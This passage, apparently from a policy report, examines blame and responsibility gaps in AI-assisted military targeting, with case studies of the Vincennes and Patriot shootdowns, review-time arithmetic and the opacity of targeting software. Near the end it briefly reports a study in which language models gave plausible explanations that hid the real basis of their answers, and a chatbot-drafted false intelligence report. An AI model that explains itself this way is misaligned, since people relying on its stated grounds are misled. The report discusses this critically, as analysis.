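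The table compares three rules for a case in which all five reviewers approve, each has the same 2 per cent doubt, and each is sure that the other four will approve.

| Rule | Other changes needed (*k*) | Responsibility of each | Blame of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reviewer can stop the strike | 0 | 1 | 0.02 |
| The majority decides | 2 | 1/3 | about 0.007 |
| Any reviewer can authorise the strike | 4 | 1/5 | 0.004 |

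In the veto chain, each reviewer has full responsibility but hardly any blame, because dividing the labour reduces what each person knows without reducing their causal power. Baker could stop the strike as surely as if he had done every job in the headquarters himself, but if he had done them all, he would have seen the older image.

Blame in this sense doesn't depend on luck. Chockler and Halpern imagine a firing squad of ten marksmen. One rifle has live bullets, the others have blanks, and nobody knows which is which. Only the marksman with the live bullets is responsible for the death, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. An officer who approved a strike on a real launcher, on evidence as thin as Baker's, would have the same degree of blame as Baker for the risk of hitting civilians.

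Trust in colleagues lowers the score further. The first of five reviewers may think an entry has a 16 per cent chance of being wrong. If she expects each of the four later reviewers to catch half of such errors independently, only one in sixteen would get past them all, so her blame score is 0.01. The last reviewer can reason the same way about the people who checked before him.

The definition works with any set of beliefs, so it can use the ones a person had or the ones they should have had. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug to a patient with high blood pressure, who dies from a side effect the doctor didn't know about. The doctor's blame is 0 under his actual beliefs. But if the side effect is well documented in the medical literature, a lawyer can argue that he should have known about it and checked the patient's blood pressure, and his blame is high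 under the beliefs he would have had if he had done so.

Judging officers by what they actually believed rewards them for not asking how often the labels are wrong. Judging them by what they should have believed can punish them for the way other people organised their work. The law uses the first standard for intent and the second for negligence. The fairest test for Baker seems to be what he would have believed if he had taken the steps open to him. If the older image would have changed that belief, the difference should count against whoever kept the image from him.

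Blame also depends on which outcome people have to answer for. Thompson wants investigators to describe that outcome precisely, and to include patterns of decisions as well as single ones. Suppose a general's staff approve 100 entries a day, each with a 2 per cent chance of being civilian. She should expect two civilian targets a day, and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 87 per cent. If she could have ordered checks that would have caught them all, her degree of blame for at least one such strike that day is about 0.87. Each officer below her still has a degree of blame of 0.02 for each approval.

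### Checks that fail together

The usual remedy for errors is to add another reviewer. Suppose that each of five reviewers catches half of the errors that reach them. If their checks are independent, about 3 per cent of errors get past all five. But if they all read the same record and the fault is in the record, an error that the first reviewer misses may get past the rest too. In the worst case, the five together miss half of the errors, as many as one reviewer would miss alone.

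Real chains presumably fall in between. If a fifth of errors are either missed by every check or caught by every check, and the checks are independent for the rest, five checks miss 12.5 per cent of errors. Ten checks still miss about 10 per cent, and adding more would not bring the figure below 10 per cent.

In the yard case, the weaponeer, the lawyer and Baker had different questions to answer, but all relied on the same label to identify the vehicle. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) describes a similar problem in networks of AI agents. One agent's output becomes another's input, so errors can spread and grow, and they are hard to detect or attribute. The paper gives no error rates for targeting staffs, so it is unclear how close they come to the worst case.

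Reviewers may also underestimate the risk if they don't know that earlier checks share faults. Suppose that a staff receives 1,600 nominations, of which 400 are wrong, and that each check catches half of the errors without rejecting any sound target. After four independent checks, 25 wrong nominations remain among 1,225, so the fifth reviewer faces a 2 per cent risk. If all four checks catch the same errors, 200 wrong nominations remain among 1,400, and the risk is 14 per cent. A fifth reviewer who wrongly assumes that the checks were independent will think the risk is 2 per cent when it is 14 per cent. If her blame is proportional to the risk she believed she was taking, it is a seventh of what it would have been had she known that the checks caught the same errors.

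Requiring many signatures can make each signer more confident and less blameworthy without reducing the risk of striking the wrong target. One person checking the yard against a register of drilling permits might have helped more than four people rereading the file.

### Responsibility voids

Philosophers use the phrase "responsibility gap" for two different problems. The better-known one concerns machines that cannot bear blame. The other can arise without a machine, when a group's procedure produces an outcome for which no member is individually responsible. The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees call the second problem a responsibility void.

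Suppose three officers vote separately on whether the vehicle is a launcher, whether the yard is clear of civilians and whether friendly troops are at a safe distance. The headquarters approves a strike if a majority accepts each condition. Each officer votes against a different condition, so all three pass 2–1 and the headquarters approves the strike, even though every officer would have refused if asked about the strike as a whole.

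Each officer scores 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure, because changing one of their yes votes would have defeated the target. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which people are responsible only if at some point they could have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. None of the three officers could, since the other two might have outvoted them on everything, so there is a responsibility gap by that definition.

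Braham and van Hees studied procedures of this kind in 2018, using another definition of responsibility. Naumov and Tao report that Braham and van Hees proved that a procedure without voids must either make one person a dictator or have a property called "fragmentation", which roughly means that different people answer for different features of the outcome. A targeting staff is fragmented in this way by design, with the analyst answering for the label and the weaponeer for the munition.

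When several people can each veto a strike, a mistaken strike leaves no responsibility void, even by the stricter definition. Naumov and Tao's example is the rule for launching American Minuteman II nuclear missiles. The president has to authorise the launch, and then two officers have to turn keys at the same moment. Any of the three can prevent a launch, so all three are responsible if one happens. If there is no launch, nobody is responsible, because nobody could have guaranteed one. Similarly, if a targeting chain approves a strike that kills four drillers, everyone who could have refused it is responsible. If a real launcher escapes because one reviewer hesitated, there is a void, although her superiors may still blame her.

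That definition ignores what people know. If Bob draws a straw without being able to see which is short, he could have drawn the other one, but it would be odd to blame him. Naumov and Tao therefore look for a definition that also requires people to know how to prevent the outcome.

Unlike Bob, who has no choice that is sure to be safe, Baker could have prevented every mistaken strike by refusing every entry. He knew how to do that, but no headquarters would keep an approver who did. His job was to reject the rigs and approve the launchers, and in that job he was in no better position than Bob.

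Voids can also arise when harm comes from a combination of acts that nobody can veto. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) imagine three factories and three lakes, with each factory next to two lakes. The factories take turns dumping waste, and the fish in a lake die if two factories dump there. The first factory dumps in lake A and the second in lake C. The third can reach only A and C, so it kills fish whichever it chooses. The second could have chosen differently, but it could not have guaranteed that the third would then avoid killing fish. No factory is responsible by the strict definition. If one company owns the second and third factories, the void disappears, because that company can always save the fish.

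In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) study procedures in which people act in turn and can see what the others have done. They prove that if such a procedure never makes two people responsible for the same outcome, it must at some point let one person decide the outcome alone. An armed force that wants several people to be able to stop a strike must therefore accept that they will share responsibility for it.

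Mohsen and Naumov treat shared responsibility as a safeguard and look for procedures that make at least a given number of people responsible for every harm. They prove that if any division of the decisions makes at least two people responsible for every harm, some division does so with only two people involved. Requiring a third person's approval might still be worthwhile, but only for what that person notices. Mohsen and Naumov's definition of responsibility does not cover this benefit, because it concerns power over the outcome.

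### The gap when a human decides

The argument about machines goes back to Andreas Matthias, who wrote in 2004 that a machine that keeps learning may act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict. Matthias reasoned that people are responsible only for what they can control, so nobody may be responsible for what such a machine does. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. If a robotic aircraft decides to bomb surrendering soldiers, neither its programmers nor the commander who sent it chose the target, and punishing the aircraft makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because fighting a war justly requires that somebody can answer for the deaths.

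This argument fails at an early step for decision support, because humans still make the decision, however unpredictable the model's label was. A gap could arise only because those humans lacked knowledge. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, describes the worry about humans working with AI as one of distributed agency that obscures responsibility. An inquiry may struggle to identify who was responsible even when someone was.

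In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) deny that even autonomous machines create responsibility gaps. They argue that some harms are blameless, and that for the others the blame is indirect and falls on people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. Their reasoning is easy to apply to Baker. If he had good grounds to trust the entry, such as a long record of accurate labels, he is in the position of an officer who relied on a scout with a good reputation. If he had no such grounds, he took a risk that he can be asked to explain. Any remaining blame would go to whoever told him the system was reliable without testing it properly, or gave him a file without the date. If all of them took proper care, the deaths were an accident.

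This seems right as far as it goes, but the case is harder when everybody was a little careless and reasonably trusted somebody else. If five reviewers in a veto chain each have a 2 per cent doubt, each has a responsibility of 1 and a blame of 0.02. Chockler and Halpern don't mean people to add these numbers up, but even the total blame would be only 0.1. Each reviewer deserves some blame, so there is no void, but the blame falls short of the harm. Thompson observed this shortfall in organisations long before they used machine learning. Blaming Baker for the difference would make him a moral crumple zone, an operator who takes the blame for a failure over which he had little control.

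Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, go further and call the concept of a responsibility gap incoherent. One reason to think so is that blame is appropriate only if somebody meets the conditions for it, so there can be no case where blame is appropriate but nobody meets them. This objection has little force against a weaker definition, in which the harm only *seems* to call for blame. Even if the drillers' families were wrong to feel strongly that someone deserves blame, the state would still have to deal with them. *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* challenges believers in the gap to explain when one occurs and why it would matter. The families' demand for an answer at least partly meets that challenge.

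Nyholm and Lang believe that opaque AI in healthcare does create responsibility gaps. They propose that the people involved voluntarily take some responsibility for harms that are not strictly their fault. A general could do the same for the drillers by meeting the families, explaining what happened and paying compensation, without pretending to have known about the rig. Thompson warns, however, that officials often "take responsibility" without facing consequences. Under Bovens's definition of accountability, the general would also have to answer questions from a forum that could impose consequences.

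So far the dispute has been about blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci call this the culpability gap and argue that there are three others. A gap in moral accountability opens when people can no longer understand and explain their own part in what happened, like Baker, who could say only that the target was on the list. A gap in public accountability opens when citizens cannot get an explanation from the institutions that act for them, for instance because the file is secret and the model belongs to a company. A gap in active responsibility opens when people who build or use a system do not notice that they have a duty to prevent future harm, or cannot fulfil it. An engineer who thinks of the work as labelling vehicles, for example, might never ask what happens to a drilling rig with the wrong label. *Don't blame me*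 (2026) instead investigates how far overseers feel responsible when a support system restricts what they can do.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp could be right about culpability and the other three gaps could remain open. A board that correctly finds Baker blameless has still learned nothing from him about why the drillers died. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore criticise those who dismiss the gap as a false problem, those who think it can't be solved, and those who expect a single legal or technical tool to fix it.

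### Control gaps

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp propose speaking of control gaps instead of responsibility gaps. In their 2023 paper, a machine has a control gap if it poses more risk than is morally acceptable. Their 2024 paper defines the gap as the difference between the causal control an agent exercises and the moral control it should have. Both papers are about artificial agents, but the second definition also fits a human approver such as Baker, who could stop any strike but couldn't tell which ones he ought to stop.

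This is close to the difference between formal and operational accountability, and it has a practical advantage over talk of blame. An inspector could find Baker's control gap before anyone had died by asking him to explain a few of the entries he had approved. A search for someone to blame usually starts only after someone has died. But an inspector could know that an approver lacks control without knowing who should have given it to him. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) keeps both concerns and divides the old concept into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". That seems sensible, because being unable to find out who saw the older image is a different problem from finding that the approver could never have seen it.

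Filler argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that any accountability gap that comes with military AI results from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice". He compares trusting an algorithm without questioning it to ordering fire on an unverified report, and says that a complete log can help investigators hold a commander to account but can't take the commander's place. He also holds a commander responsible for choosing a worse human process when a well-constrained AI system would have spared civilians.

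Filler is right that people decided what Baker could see and how many entries he had to approve, and that they could have decided otherwise. But an inquiry may not be able to name them. Thompson points out that an organisation's design is often the work of many people over many years, some of whom have since left. Perhaps no one both knew about a defect and had the power to fix it. The problem of many hands then arises again among the people who designed the organisation.

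Thompson proposes appointing overseers in advance who are independent and knowledgeable enough to find such defects, and holding them to account if they don't. In the headquarters that struck the yard, an overseer would have had to notice that the officer who approved targets couldn't open the older image, and to ask whether the officer would have had time to look at it with more entries waiting.

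## Time pressure and the minutes available for each decision

A crew who believe a missile is flying towards them have until it arrives to decide. An officer like Major Baker, with a queue of planned targets, has as long as his headquarters gives him. Either may approve a strike in under a minute and later explain that there was no time to check. The crew have the better excuse, but official inquiries into shootdowns in 1988 and 2003 suggest that even their deadline depends partly on decisions other people made without time pressure.

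### Seven minutes aboard the *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off for Dubai from an Iranian airport that military aircraft also used. The flight was 27 minutes late. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire seven minutes and five seconds after the ship's radar detected the airliner. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's report for the US Department of Defense, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), reconstructs those minutes from the crew's testimony and the tapes of the ship's Aegis system.

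The tapes show an ordinary flight. The aircraft climbed steadily until the missiles hit it. Its transponder, a radio that replies automatically to signals from ships and ground stations, sent only a code of the type civilian aircraft use. The ship's crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving at them.

The mistake began about three minutes in, when the sailor who identified aircraft saw a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He had selected the airliner on his console, but the device that sent signals to transponders didn't automatically follow the selected aircraft. It was still set to the area around the airport, where a military plane on the ground could have replied. He announced a possible F-14, and another operator put that label on the large screen. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else disputed the label.

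Rogers had known about the aircraft for about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire, and he had spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship had turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, throwing equipment around the control room. His superior agreed that he could fire at 20 nautical miles if the aircraft ignored warnings. It did not respond, but Rogers waited until it was 11 to 12 miles away, which gave the crew well over a minute more.

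They didn't use it to correct the mistake. In the last half-minute before the decision, the sailor who coordinated tactical information reported that the aircraft was losing height. The large screens could not display altitude, but a small readout at his console showed the plane climbing, and so did the one in front of the officer who passed the report to Rogers. Fogarty thought that the sailor might have confused altitude with range, which was falling. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he was so sure the plane was an F-14 that he unconsciously made the data fit that belief. Another crew member remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed through 33 seconds after the missiles hit it.

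The two senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much this error mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the report of a dive might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably wasn't decisive, and neither was the F-14 label, because an unidentified aircraft that came from Iran, ignored warnings and kept approaching would have looked dangerous enough without them. The task force's directives required ships to class every aircraft from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy".

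If Crowe was right, correcting both errors might not have saved the 290 people on board, because someone would still have needed positive evidence that the plane was civilian. Samuel Cox's *The Fog of War* (2018) describes two occasions when the crew nearly got such evidence. A sailor checked the airline timetable but overlooked the flight, partly because the room was dark, the plane was late and its two airports were in different time zones. The captain of a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, concluded that the aircraft was an airliner but didn't say so, because he assumed that the *Vincennes* had better information.

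### Machine or crew

*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) gives a different account, in which Aegis mislabelled the airliner with a fighter icon and the crew believed it despite contrary data. Crootof names automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's conclusions, as a primary cause. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, which reported the leaked findings in 1988, instead attributed the error to overwrought sailors who misread good radar data.

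The official record is much closer to Time's version. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types, and the crew supplied the F-14 label. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired on the airliner if he had relied only on the computer's data.

That doesn't clear the people who designed the equipment. They built a device that could send its identification query to one aircraft while its operator was looking at another, and they left altitude off the screens the captain used. Once a sailor typed "F-14", the label appeared on the same display as the radar's accurate measurements. Fogarty recommended changes to both the device and the display. After trying a mock-up, Crowe wanted the captain to have a way to separate crucial information from the rest.

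Cox, who directed the Navy's history command, describes another design problem. Aegis first tracked the airliner as number 4474, then switched to 4131, the number the *Sides* was using. The number 4474 went to an American jet over the Gulf of Oman. According to Cox, Rogers asked what 4474 was doing and was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

The US Department of Defense inquiry ruled out a mix-up of tracks, but it found only that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, which would have been a different error from the one in Cox's version. The inquiry's timeline shows that an operator opened track 4474 for five seconds, a minute or two before Rogers fired. At that time, the number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. This doesn't prove Cox's version but makes it hard to dismiss.

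### One minute at a Patriot battery

In 2003, by contrast, the software mislabelled an aircraft. On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the screen at an American Patriot battery showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery's crew. The crew queried its transponder and got no reply. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) says they had about one minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen aboard the Tornado.

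The British board of inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. It is hard to blame them for not waiting, since a crew that hesitates over a real missile may not survive. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the rules.

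But much of what went wrong in that minute resulted from slower decisions. The programmers had based the software's criteria on anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and the board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. The battery had gone into action while its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace. They also lacked the codes for a transponder mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its own crew didn't know about. The Army had trained the Patriot crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had given them little practice in recognising false alarms.

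On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. According to The Washington Post's *Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), operators at two batteries and a command centre mistook his jet for an Iraqi missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* noted that the published summary of the investigation didn't explain why. Two batteries running the same software can easily make the same mistake, but the command centre may have taken reports from both as confirmation.

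John Hawley studied both shootdowns for the Army Research Laboratory. His *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in that campaign. Nine of them destroyed ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the operators' training never covered this. The Army's inquiry said that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

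The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, found that Patriot's largely automatic procedure would have suited the heavy missile attack its designers had expected. In Iraq, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had recognised every missile and mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would still have raised about four false alarms along with the nine real ones. Nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong, which would have given an operator who knew this a reason to hesitate.

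The board called the batteries' missile defence a substantial success, with no damage or deaths from the nine missiles, and didn't conclude that they should have acted more slowly. It recommended giving operators more control over the system's major actions, which meant changes to the software, displays and training that can't be made in the minute before a missile arrives.

### A thousand targets a day

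When targets are planned in advance, the officer reviewing a file is rarely under immediate threat from the target, so the time pressure comes from the number of files to review.

*When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, by Marijan, reports that American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports of about 5,000 targets in 96 hours during the early phases, 2,000 of them reportedly generated by the language model Grok. They also mention a Pentagon ambition to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. The official total of 13,000 targets in 38 days averages about 342 a day, far fewer than in the opening days.

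These rates measure how quickly targets were struck, not how quickly they were reviewed. Staff may have approved many of the first day's targets weeks or months earlier. That would have given them more time to check each one, but the files could also have gone out of date before the strikes. Analysts had reportedly warned that some Iranian files were old. Staff would not have had this extra time to check targets that the software proposed during the war.

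The number of targets has grown, but the Army's exercises with Maven suggest that 20 people can do the work of 2,000. Central Command doesn't seem to have published how many people reviewed its targets in Iran, so any estimate of the time they had for each target depends on a guess at the number of reviewers.

Suppose a headquarters has 20 reviewers who each work a 12-hour shift. Together they have 20 × 12 × 60 = 14,400 minutes a day. If 1,000 targets need review each day, each target gets 14.4 minutes, or 7.2 minutes from each reviewer if two people must check it. The table shows the time available per target at other daily rates with the same hypothetical staff.

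| Targets to review | Minutes each, one reviewer | Minutes each, two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 342 a day (the 38-day average) | 42 | 21 |
| 1,000 a day | 14.4 | 7.2 |
| 1,250 a day (5,000 in 96 hours) | 11.5 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 in one hour, with all 20 on duty | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Reviewers would have less time than the last row shows if 1,000 targets arrived every hour, day and night. The headquarters would have to split its 20 reviewers between two shifts, leaving 36 seconds for each target. That is only 16 seconds more than the 20 seconds that Israeli officers reportedly spent on some approvals in Gaza, a figure the Israeli military disputes.

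All these figures are upper limits, because they include time that reviewers spend on meals, phone calls and handovers. They are also based only on the targets that a force strikes. If reviewers reject one nomination for every one they approve, they have to read twice as many files, and the time for each falls from 14.4 minutes to 7.2.

An average of 14.4 minutes per target might still be workable, because reviewers could spend less time on easy targets and more on difficult ones. If they spent an hour on one target in ten, they would have 9.3 minutes for each of the rest. At an average of 1.2 minutes, spending an hour on one target in fifty would leave no time for the other 49. Reviewers would also have to know which target needed the hour, and nothing on Baker's screen marked the yard as a difficult case.

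With 2,000 people on the same shifts and 1,000 targets a day, each target would get 24 person-hours of work. Most of that work would be finding, copying and formatting information, so cutting the staff to 20 does not cut the checking a hundredfold. But some of the people doing that work would have handled the older photograph of the drilling rig.

### Where the saved time goes

Military officials argue that faster analysis leaves people more time to think. In a March briefing that Klare quotes, Admiral Cooper said that AI tools process huge amounts of data within seconds, and promised "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Decisions can become both smarter and faster up to a point, which a made-up example can roughly locate.

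Suppose a reviewer used to spend 50 minutes gathering the evidence on a target and 10 minutes judging it, so she finished one target an hour. Software cuts the gathering to five minutes. If she still handles one target an hour, she has 55 minutes to judge it. If her headquarters gives her two an hour, she has 25 minutes to judge each. At four an hour she is back to 10 minutes, and at six she has five, half the original time.

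So the officials' argument holds only as long as commanders don't use all the saved time for extra targets. In this example, a headquarters could double or triple the number of targets it approves and still give each one more thought than before. At four an hour, each target would get the same 10 minutes as before, but the staff would approve four times as many wrong targets if their error rate stayed the same.

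Crootof writes that AI can increase the number of targets an operator can engage, and Marijan warns that a force deliberates less when it measures success by the speed and scale of its targeting. Both describe a choice about how to use the software, and a commander who wanted fewer mistakes could instead use it to allow more time for each decision.

Woodcock and Dorsey object that friction in the targeting process gives people room to doubt and verify, so it is not inefficiency. If they are right, the 50 minutes of gathering also included some checking, though nobody had listed it. A reviewer who fetched the photographs herself might have noticed that one had no date, or that the long vehicle had been in the same place months earlier. The extra minutes for judgment would then replace some of this checking.

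This is probably true of only some of the work. Retyping coordinates from one system into another is friction too, and it mostly creates errors. One could test the officials' argument by recording how long reviewers spent on each file and what share of planted errors they caught, with and without Maven.

### Whose deadline

The enemy forces haste when waiting would mean a loss that the force can't reverse, such as a missile hitting the battery or a mobile launcher firing and driving away. Klare reports that officials valued Maven's speed in Iran because rapid, repeated strikes kept Iranian forces from recovering. That is a real military reason for speed, but it applies to some targets much more than others. The White House's total included more than 1,500 air-defence targets, which could shoot at American aircraft while a reviewer was still deciding. It also included 1,450 targets in Iran's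 industrial base. A factory will usually still be there the next day, and waiting a day to bomb it would seldom put a pilot at risk.

If each of the 1,000 daily targets needed 20 minutes of review, the 20 hypothetical reviewers could finish 720 a day, leaving 280. After four days, 1,120 targets would be waiting. The commander could then find more reviewers, strike fewer targets, leave the factories until last or tell the reviewers to work faster. Only the last option shortens each review, and it would be the commander's decision, not the enemy's.

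Who set the pace matters for who should answer when a strike goes wrong. The law requires the precautions that were practicable in the circumstances, and a commander who set the pace can hardly cite it as the reason checking was impracticable. The officer with 1.2 minutes has a much better excuse, provided he could not have slowed the queue himself.

Both sources of haste can be present in one incident. Rogers had less than four minutes to decide because an aircraft was flying towards his ship, but he had helped to put the ship there. According to Cox, he had moved the *Vincennes* 50 miles from its assigned station that morning before a superior ordered him back. When the gunboats fired near his helicopter, he returned at full speed and crossed into Iranian waters, which standing orders forbade. Some other captains thought he had brought the trouble on himself. Crowe put the main responsibility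 on Iran, for starting the gunfight and letting an airliner fly into it. Both views could be right, and either way Rogers had very little time by the end.

The Australian commander in The Cove's fictional scenario is in a similar position. At 02:47 the commander has 90 seconds to authorise a strike, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. An allied intelligence cell has spent the previous 16 hours studying the target. If the target is about to move, the enemy has set the 90-second limit, but the enemy's actions would not have stopped the ally from showing the commander and the legal officer the file during those 16 hours.

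## Recommendations whose grounds the user cannot inspect

Major Baker's copy of the satellite image had no date, and an extra hour of review would not have supplied one. Time to review a target helps only if there is evidence to review, and armed forces buy targeting software partly so that people don't have to go through the evidence. In a Carnegie Endowment discussion, Katrina Manson traced Maven back to one officer's idea of a white dot on a map, which a user could click to get a target's coordinates. Such a dot saves hours of work by leaving out a lot of information, which may include the one detail that would have made a reviewer doubt the target.

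### From the sensor to the screen

Baker's entry described one launcher, with high priority, high confidence and a label confirmed by an analyst. The following example uses invented numbers to show one way that entry could have been produced.

The satellite photographed the yard once, from one angle. In an image with half-metre pixels, a 12-metre vehicle is a strip 24 pixels long. *AI for Military Decision Making* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that sensor availability and enemy deception can skew a system's data and therefore its output. Satellites may cover one valley every few hours and the next one weekly, and a good decoy is built to look like a launcher.

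A detection model then assigned the strip a 94 per cent chance of being a launcher, 5 per cent of being a drilling rig and 1 per cent of being something else. The display showed only the most likely label, so nobody later in the process saw the correct one, although it was in the model's output.

Next, the software searched its databases for the location and found a two-year-old report of a missile unit about a kilometre away. From then on the file described the yard as "associated with a missile unit", without giving the report's age or the unit's distance.

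A scoring program combined the label and the association into a single figure. But the analyst had confirmed the label partly because of the old report, so the figure counted that report twice. The program then ranked the yard against other targets. A ranking doesn't show the gaps between scores, so the top two may have scored 91 and 90, or 91 and 40. "High priority" describes how much the commander wants launchers destroyed, not how likely this vehicle is to be one, though a tired reader could easily confuse the two.

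Finally, a language model summarised the file as "imagery and earlier reporting indicate a mobile launcher". It would be hard to point to a false word in that summary, but Baker would take it to mean that two independent sources agreed a launcher was there now. The headquarters had only an undated picture and an old report about somewhere nearby.

Human staff officers also leave dates out of one-page briefs, and did so long before Maven. Software could improve on those briefs if every phrase in its summary linked to the image or report behind it and the reader had permission to open the link.

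### Four kinds of opacity

Critics often call such a system a "black box", which runs together four problems with different remedies.

One reason users can't inspect the grounds for a recommendation is that nobody can explain the model. A neural network computes its label from millions of learned numbers, and even its engineers can't turn those numbers into reasons an officer could check. They can test how often the label is right and in what conditions, which is useful but doesn't explain any particular label.

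Hidden sources and dates are a simpler problem, because the information exists and someone left it off the screen. If the display omits a record's age, the user can't tell an outdated record, like the one Air Force Times links to the strike on the school in Minab, from a current one.

Secrecy can also keep users from inspecting the grounds for a recommendation, as it did when Baker lacked the clearance to read the intercept. A supplier may treat its training data and test results as trade secrets, and the armed force may keep the model's wartime record from the supplier, whose engineers then never hear about the drilling rigs. Some of this secrecy protects lives, since a leaked intercept can expose whoever made it possible. A colleague with the right clearance could check the intercept and vouch for it, and Baker could then at least question that colleague.

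An officer can ask for the reasons behind an option the software lists, but is unlikely to ask about one it leaves out. Maven ranks the aircraft and batteries that could hit the launcher, but its ranking does not include waiting until the next satellite pass. "Drilling rig" was another option that had dropped out before Baker saw the entry. Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that these systems structure the decision before the human enters it, and their objection applies most directly to these missing options.

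An officer can have operational accountability for a decision that began with an unexplainable model, provided there is some other way to check the conclusion. Much of the technical work on opacity tries to explain models, but even a perfect explanation of the label would have helped Baker less than a date. He might have learned that the network responded to a long chassis with a tube on top, which a drilling rig also has. Experienced imagery analysts can't always say how they recognise a vehicle either, and armies trust them because of their record and because they can look again when asked.

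The distinction also matters for blame. Although someone chose to buy the neural network, nobody chose to make neural networks hard to understand. An inquiry can, however, ask people why they left the date off the display, restricted the intercept and offered no option to wait.

### Scores and explanations

A confidence score of 94 per cent is informative if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 94 of every 100 items given that score are correct. The roughly six wrong items have the same score as the correct ones, so Baker needs other evidence to tell whether his entry is one of them.

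Calibration can also fail when the surroundings change. Suppose a detector flags 94 per cent of launchers and 6 per cent of other long vehicles. In a test with equal numbers of each, 94 per cent of its flags are right. The force then uses it around a town with 1,000 long vehicles, of which 20 are launchers. It flags about 19 of the launchers and about 59 of the other 980 vehicles, so only 24 per cent of its flags are right, although the yellow boxes marking them look the same as they did in the test.

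In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a US Air Force intelligence official, described an experiment with a target-recognition program that had worked well on images of a missile taken at a slant. When its developers gave it images taken from nearly overhead, it was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time, though its confidence score was 90 per cent.

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven are out of date, because its models have changed since they were reported. Manson reported for Bloomberg in February 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, against about 60 per cent for Maven, and that Maven's rate could fall below 30 per cent in snow. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have published newer figures, even though Maven has since been used in a war. An officer would in any case need the error rate for the specific sensor, weather and type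 of vehicle, since one number for the whole system could be badly wrong for a vehicle in a desert town.

A chatbot will write an explanation for almost any conclusion, but the explanation may not reveal the real grounds for it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to pick A on new questions, and wrote plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern. Those were older models, but a newer model's explanation still needs to be checked against other evidence. Readers may also be overconfident. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) cites a Princeton study in which a popular chatbot's answers raised people's confidence without bringing them closer to the truth.

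An explanation is useful when it directs the officer to a source, for example by giving an image number or the date of a report. The officer can then examine the source itself, which is the evidence. The explanation only saves the officer from having to search for it.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship. In September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN, that the report was wrong and had been written with the help of a chatbot.

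Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that an analyst at Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified what was on board. The analyst used AI again to rewrite this conclusion in the usual format of an intelligence report, which the military circulated. Aircraft were already in the air when officials checked the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and stopped the operation.

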